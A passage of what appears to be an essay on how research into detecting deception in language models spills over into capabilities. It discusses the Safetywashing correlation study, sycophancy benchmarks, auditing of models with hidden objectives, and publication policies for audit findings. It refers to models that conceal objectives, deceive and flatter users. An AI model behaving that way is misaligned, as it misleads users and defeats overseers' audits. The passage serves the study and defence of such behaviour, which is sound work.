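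One person who replied to Payor was more hopeful, expecting progress to favour models that people can understand. Payor answered that an AI built from understandable parts could still be impossible to understand as a whole. Hobbhahn and Chan saw merit in both views. They thought efficient, interpretable models might be better than models that come from scale and trial and error, but expected developers to quickly modify the new designs in ways that made them harder to interpret. The same amount of spillover may therefore do less harm when it comes with better understanding, but only if developers can still understand the models after modifying them.

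### What *Safetywashing* can measure

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues give the best-known measure of how closely safety and capabilities are connected. They used three steps to test which safety benchmarks mainly reward greater capability.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge. They then found the single weighted combination of scores that varied most across models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
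2. They scored the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer.
3. They computed the Spearman correlation between the two, which compares only the order of the models. If *g* is the gap between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models, it equals 1 − 6 × (sum of *g*²)/(*n*³ − *n*).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The two ranks differ by 1 for four of the models and match for the other, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

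About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities. TruthfulQA, which researchers often use in experiments on deception, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its correlation with capabilities was 0.81, compared with an average of about 0.68 between capability benchmarks. A sycophancy test had a correlation of −0.67 with capabilities, because more capable models were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to want. Ren and colleagues consider tests of such tendencies a better basis for measuring honesty than tests of misconceptions.

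These figures don't provide a value for *d*, *m* or *V*. The study left out transparency research and trojans because they had no well-established benchmarks, so it doesn't cover most of the tools auditors use. More importantly, the correlations compare models and don't measure the effect of a project, which is what spillover means. More training compute raises both a model's capabilities and its TruthfulQA score, which would produce a high correlation even if truthfulness work had never improved a model.

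A deception detector could easily have a misleading score of this kind. If probes worked better on larger models because those models represent deception more clearly, detection accuracy would correlate strongly with capabilities even though the probes had contributed nothing to them. Conversely, a benchmark for hidden objectives might have zero correlation with capabilities even if the NLA that a team built to do well on it saved the developer millions of dollars in training.

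The result can also depend on which models the researchers compare. *Safetywashing* gives the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while an alternative measure that removes the part reflecting accuracy correlated at 0.20. But the Brier score may work well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, because accuracy then changes little.

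The method is still useful for choosing what to reward. If funders judge deception research by a benchmark whose scores rise with scale, a team can do well by training a bigger model, and that would increase *d*. Ren and colleagues also warn that people tend to label work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. A general-purpose tool from such a team could therefore escape scrutiny.

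Estimating *m* requires evidence about what would have happened without the deception work. Researchers could record how long it takes for an independent version of a released tool to appear, and ask funders what they would have paid for without the audit. They could also ask the designers of new models which findings they used, as Hobbhahn and Chan did, and whether they would have reached the same design without them. Answers to the last question would be unreliable, but they would bear directly on *m*.

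### Ways to lower the spillover, and their costs

The easiest change is to reuse released tools, which keeps *m* close to zero. An auditor who wants a quick reading of an open model can already use the improved Jacobian lens, since Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code, finished lenses and an online demonstration. But released tools fit only some models, rarely the most capable ones, so an auditor who builds nothing new may have no white-box tool for the frontier model that most needs an audit. So far this has limited audits less than it might seem, because black-box methods often did as well as white-box tools or better in auditing games.

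Funders could also spend more on model organisms and labelled examples of deception. These are less useful for building models than a new dictionary is, and detectors need them whichever tool works best. But planted flaws may differ from real ones, and labels for strategic deception remain disputed. No current tool helped much with the best-concealed models in AuditBench, and funding only test cases would improve measurement of this failure without fixing it.

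Another option is to publish an audit's verdict separately from its mechanistic findings. The public report could state what the model concealed, how often, under what conditions and how confident the auditors are. A restricted annex would hold details that could help someone train a model, such as which rewards taught the audited model to deceive and which features revealed the deception. OpenAI's pilot assessments already include part of this arrangement, since Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

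Separate publication makes the verdict harder to check. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods were too different to compare. The third team could not have worked this out if the first two had published only their verdicts. The risk is greater for tools known to confabulate, such as NLAs. A second auditor could review the annex in confidence, though this would take scarce staff away from other audits. The developer would also still see everything, so separate publication would reduce what rivals learn but not what the developer gains.

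For an audit that builds a new tool, a delay may be better than permanent secrecy. If another group would publish a similar tool in six months, withholding the method until then prevents nearly all of the spillover to outsiders, though outside safety researchers also go without it during that time. Withholding it longer gains little, because developers can use the other group's version.

Payor suggested ways to share unpublished work in the meantime, including invitation-only workshops and a site where authors choose their readers, perhaps with a legal promise not to use the work for capabilities. He was not confident that the site would work. Newcomers and independent researchers would have the most trouble getting access. If 1a3orn's argument about tinkering is right, a tool with few users would also improve more slowly as a detector.
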